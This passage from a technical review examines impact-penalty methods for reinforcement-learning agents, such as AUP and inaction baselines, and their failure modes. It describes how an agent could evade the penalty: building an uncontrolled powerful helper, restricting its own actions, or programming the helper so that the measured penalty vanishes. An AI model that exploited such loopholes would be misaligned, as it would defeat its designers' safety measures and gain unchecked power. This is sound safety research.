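The trick works because an optimal value describes what would happen if the agent pursued a task it never will, so the helper can behave well in that hypothetical case and badly in the real one. Rollouts make this harder. If the penalty compares the two branches after several no-ops, the robot behaves the same way in the rollout as in reality, so the helper can't tell the two apart and the rollout includes the broken vase. But the helper can still acquire abilities of its own, as long as the robot's auxiliary values don't change.

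An inaction baseline from the start of the episode gives a similar result. A penalty on losses still protects the vase, because the robot's present abilities have to match those it would have had without the helper. A penalty on gains, which is meant to stop the robot from gaining power, mostly fails. If the helper obeyed the robot, the helper's abilities would count as the robot's own, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to build a powerful helper that nobody controls.

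The agent may not need a helper, because it could restrict its own future actions, for example by locking its steering so that it can only go straight. This lowers what it could achieve on the auxiliary tasks, so it can enter places where its measured ability would otherwise have risen too much.

With many auxiliary rewards, the helper has to keep many values level at once, which requires a capable designer. But the helper doesn't have to reduce the penalty to zero. If the robot would incur a penalty by doing the task itself, building the helper is worthwhile whenever doing so incurs a smaller penalty.

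One proposed repair is to count the helper's abilities too. This requires a rule for what counts as an agent. A programmed robot has options in some sense and a boulder that the agent pushes downhill does not, but a helper with a fixed program resembles the boulder. Another repair is to measure how well anyone could achieve the auxiliary goals, but the agent might then interfere with people who were getting better at them.

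A more ambitious fix uses the agent's primary reward as its only auxiliary reward. The argument is that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own task, so the designer should penalise it for becoming more able to do that task. The penalised return can never exceed the best unpenalised return, so keeping the best unpenalised return low also limits the penalised return. Later versions of this proposal ignore the reward from the present step and penalise only gains, so that the agent can still do its work.

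Critics raise three objections:

- The repair gives up on ordinary side effects. If the primary reward doesn't mention the vase, breaking it leaves the agent's ability to earn that reward unchanged.
- Doing a task well over time usually involves becoming more able to do it. The agent may therefore switch between doing nothing and pursuing its task without restraint, depending on the penalty weight.
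- Catastrophes don't always require a gain in power. A system that designs viruses might incur a penalty for reading a biology textbook but none for letting a virus escape.

The helper problem also remains. The agent can program the helper so that finishing it now and pausing for a step give the same expected reward, for example by making the helper lose a turn if it is finished on time. The difference between building and waiting is then zero again.

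Defenders reply that these are faults of particular formulas, and that earlier objections to AUP led to better designs. It is reasonable to expect further improvements, but this reply does not supply a formula that avoids the faults. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues address the harm more directly by measuring other people's values, because people lose the same amount whether the agent or its helper causes the loss. This works only if the value functions account for the helper. Nayebi protects the off-switch with a separate utility that outweighs the low-impact term, so people's control over the agent does not depend on the impact measure alone.

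### When doing nothing is dangerous

Most of these penalties treat the no-op as a safe point of comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Starting the comparison at the beginning of the episode doesn't help if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

Suppose that three auxiliary values are each 10 if the car stays on the road and 1 if a rollout of no-ops ends in a crash. PENALTY for steering is then 27 and SCALE is 3, so at λ = 0.67 AUP imposes a heavy deduction of about 6 for avoiding the crash. A penalty only on losses is too lenient instead. Scraping another car might lower each value from 10 to 8, but 8 is still above 1, so the scrape incurs no penalty. The future-task reward gives a bonus only for goals that both the real agent and the reference agent can reach. The reference agent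 has crashed and can reach almost none, so the bonus gives the real agent almost no reason to keep goals reachable.

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe. Writing such a policy takes time and isn't always feasible, and they consider this an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties can be used for continuous control. Overman and Bayati's later method also depends on a safe baseline action. The basic formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues needs no default action because it evaluates the state in which the task ends.

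### Harm in small steps, and effects that people want

The penalty weight sets the deduction for lost ability but doesn't limit the total loss. For example, a factory robot might receive a reward of 0.02 for each part it makes, while each part uses up materials and lowers every auxiliary value by 1 per cent. With the stepwise baseline, the deduction is 0.67 × 0.01, or 0.0067, which is less than the reward, so each part is worth making. SCALE shrinks as the values fall, so the deduction for the next 1 per cent never rises. After 300 parts, about 5 per cent of the original ability is left.

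The future-task reward has no SCALE, and each additional part reduces the bonus by less than the one before. With β = 1 and an average goal value that starts at 1, the first part reduces the bonus by 0.01 and the 300th by only 0.0005, so if the first part is worth making, all the later ones are too.

By contrast, when AUP uses an inaction baseline from the start of the episode, the loss from one part incurs a deduction of about 0.0067 at every later step. In a long episode at γ = 0.996, these deductions add up to as much as 1.7, so the robot makes nothing. A cap on total lost ability would allow some production and then stop it. For example, a cap of 10 per cent would allow ten parts.

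A penalty can also steer the agent towards the worse of two effects. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller earns reward for production and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions yield the same amount of product, but one releases 5 kilograms of poison and the other releases 50 kilograms of oxygen. The controller chooses the reaction that releases poison at any penalty weight, unless the weight is so high that the controller shuts the plant down.

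Attainable values would help only if the poison interfered with the auxiliary tasks more than the oxygen did. A computer that runs a plant can work equally well in poisoned air. The designer could choose or weight the value functions to reflect which effects are bad, but Lindner and colleagues point out that this requires specifying what matters across all states, which the penalty was meant to avoid. They also suggest having the agent ask the designer for feedback when the penalty is high, particularly when it conflicts with the task reward. In the vat levels, such an agent could have asked whether to smash a vat with someone inside.

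Later work has addressed parts of the 2021 review. One rule now adjusts the penalty weight, but only if someone can observe the harm. Tong and colleagues show in small grids that an empathy term can justify a useful but destructive act. Neither result provides a general way to choose a baseline or to tell wanted effects from unwanted ones.

### What training leaves behind

Even a perfect definition would restrain only the trained agent, not one still learning. Lindner and colleagues leave accidents during learning to the field of safe exploration. A designer would have to train the agent in a simulator that contains the fragile things the agent will meet later.

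In a later note on his web page about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He argues that in many cases a reward works more like a learning rate for each piece of data.

The basic update behind methods such as PPO makes this concrete. After the agent takes action a in state s, training changes the policy's weights by

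α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size, A is the advantage, π(a | s) is the probability of the action, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. Doubling the advantage has the same effect as doubling the step size for that one action, and a negative advantage reverses the direction. In the living room, the short cut was worth 0.008 more than the detour without a penalty and about 0.14 less with one. The penalty therefore makes breaking the vase less likely, but nothing in the update requires the policy to represent lost ability or to care about it.

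If the vase always stood on the left during training, a policy that keeps to the right earns as much penalised reward as one that protects the vase wherever it stands. If the vase later stands on the right, the first policy breaks it. An accurate Q-network would not prevent this, because the program no longer computes a penalty at that point.

The SafeLife results are therefore evidence that training with the penalty produced policies that destroyed fewer green cells, not that those policies aim to preserve options. This makes the tests on unfamiliar levels more informative than the main comparison, in which the agents faced the same eight levels again. Neither kind of test covers most of the faults described above, because SafeLife has a safe no-op, has no other agents whose abilities the score measures, and doesn't let the player build and program a helper. Turner was pleased that AUP scaled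 to SafeLife with less engineering than he expected, but he remained somewhat pessimistic about directly penalising the impact of artificial general intelligence.

His view of reward also changes how the helper objection applies. A trained policy won't build a helper just because a helper would score well. It would have to try some of the steps during training and receive more reward for them, or learn to search for plans that score well. Turner and colleagues' planning agent and Overman and Bayati's method instead use the penalty to choose each action, so they don't depend on habits from training. They will choose a plan that exploits the formula whenever it scores best among the options they compare.
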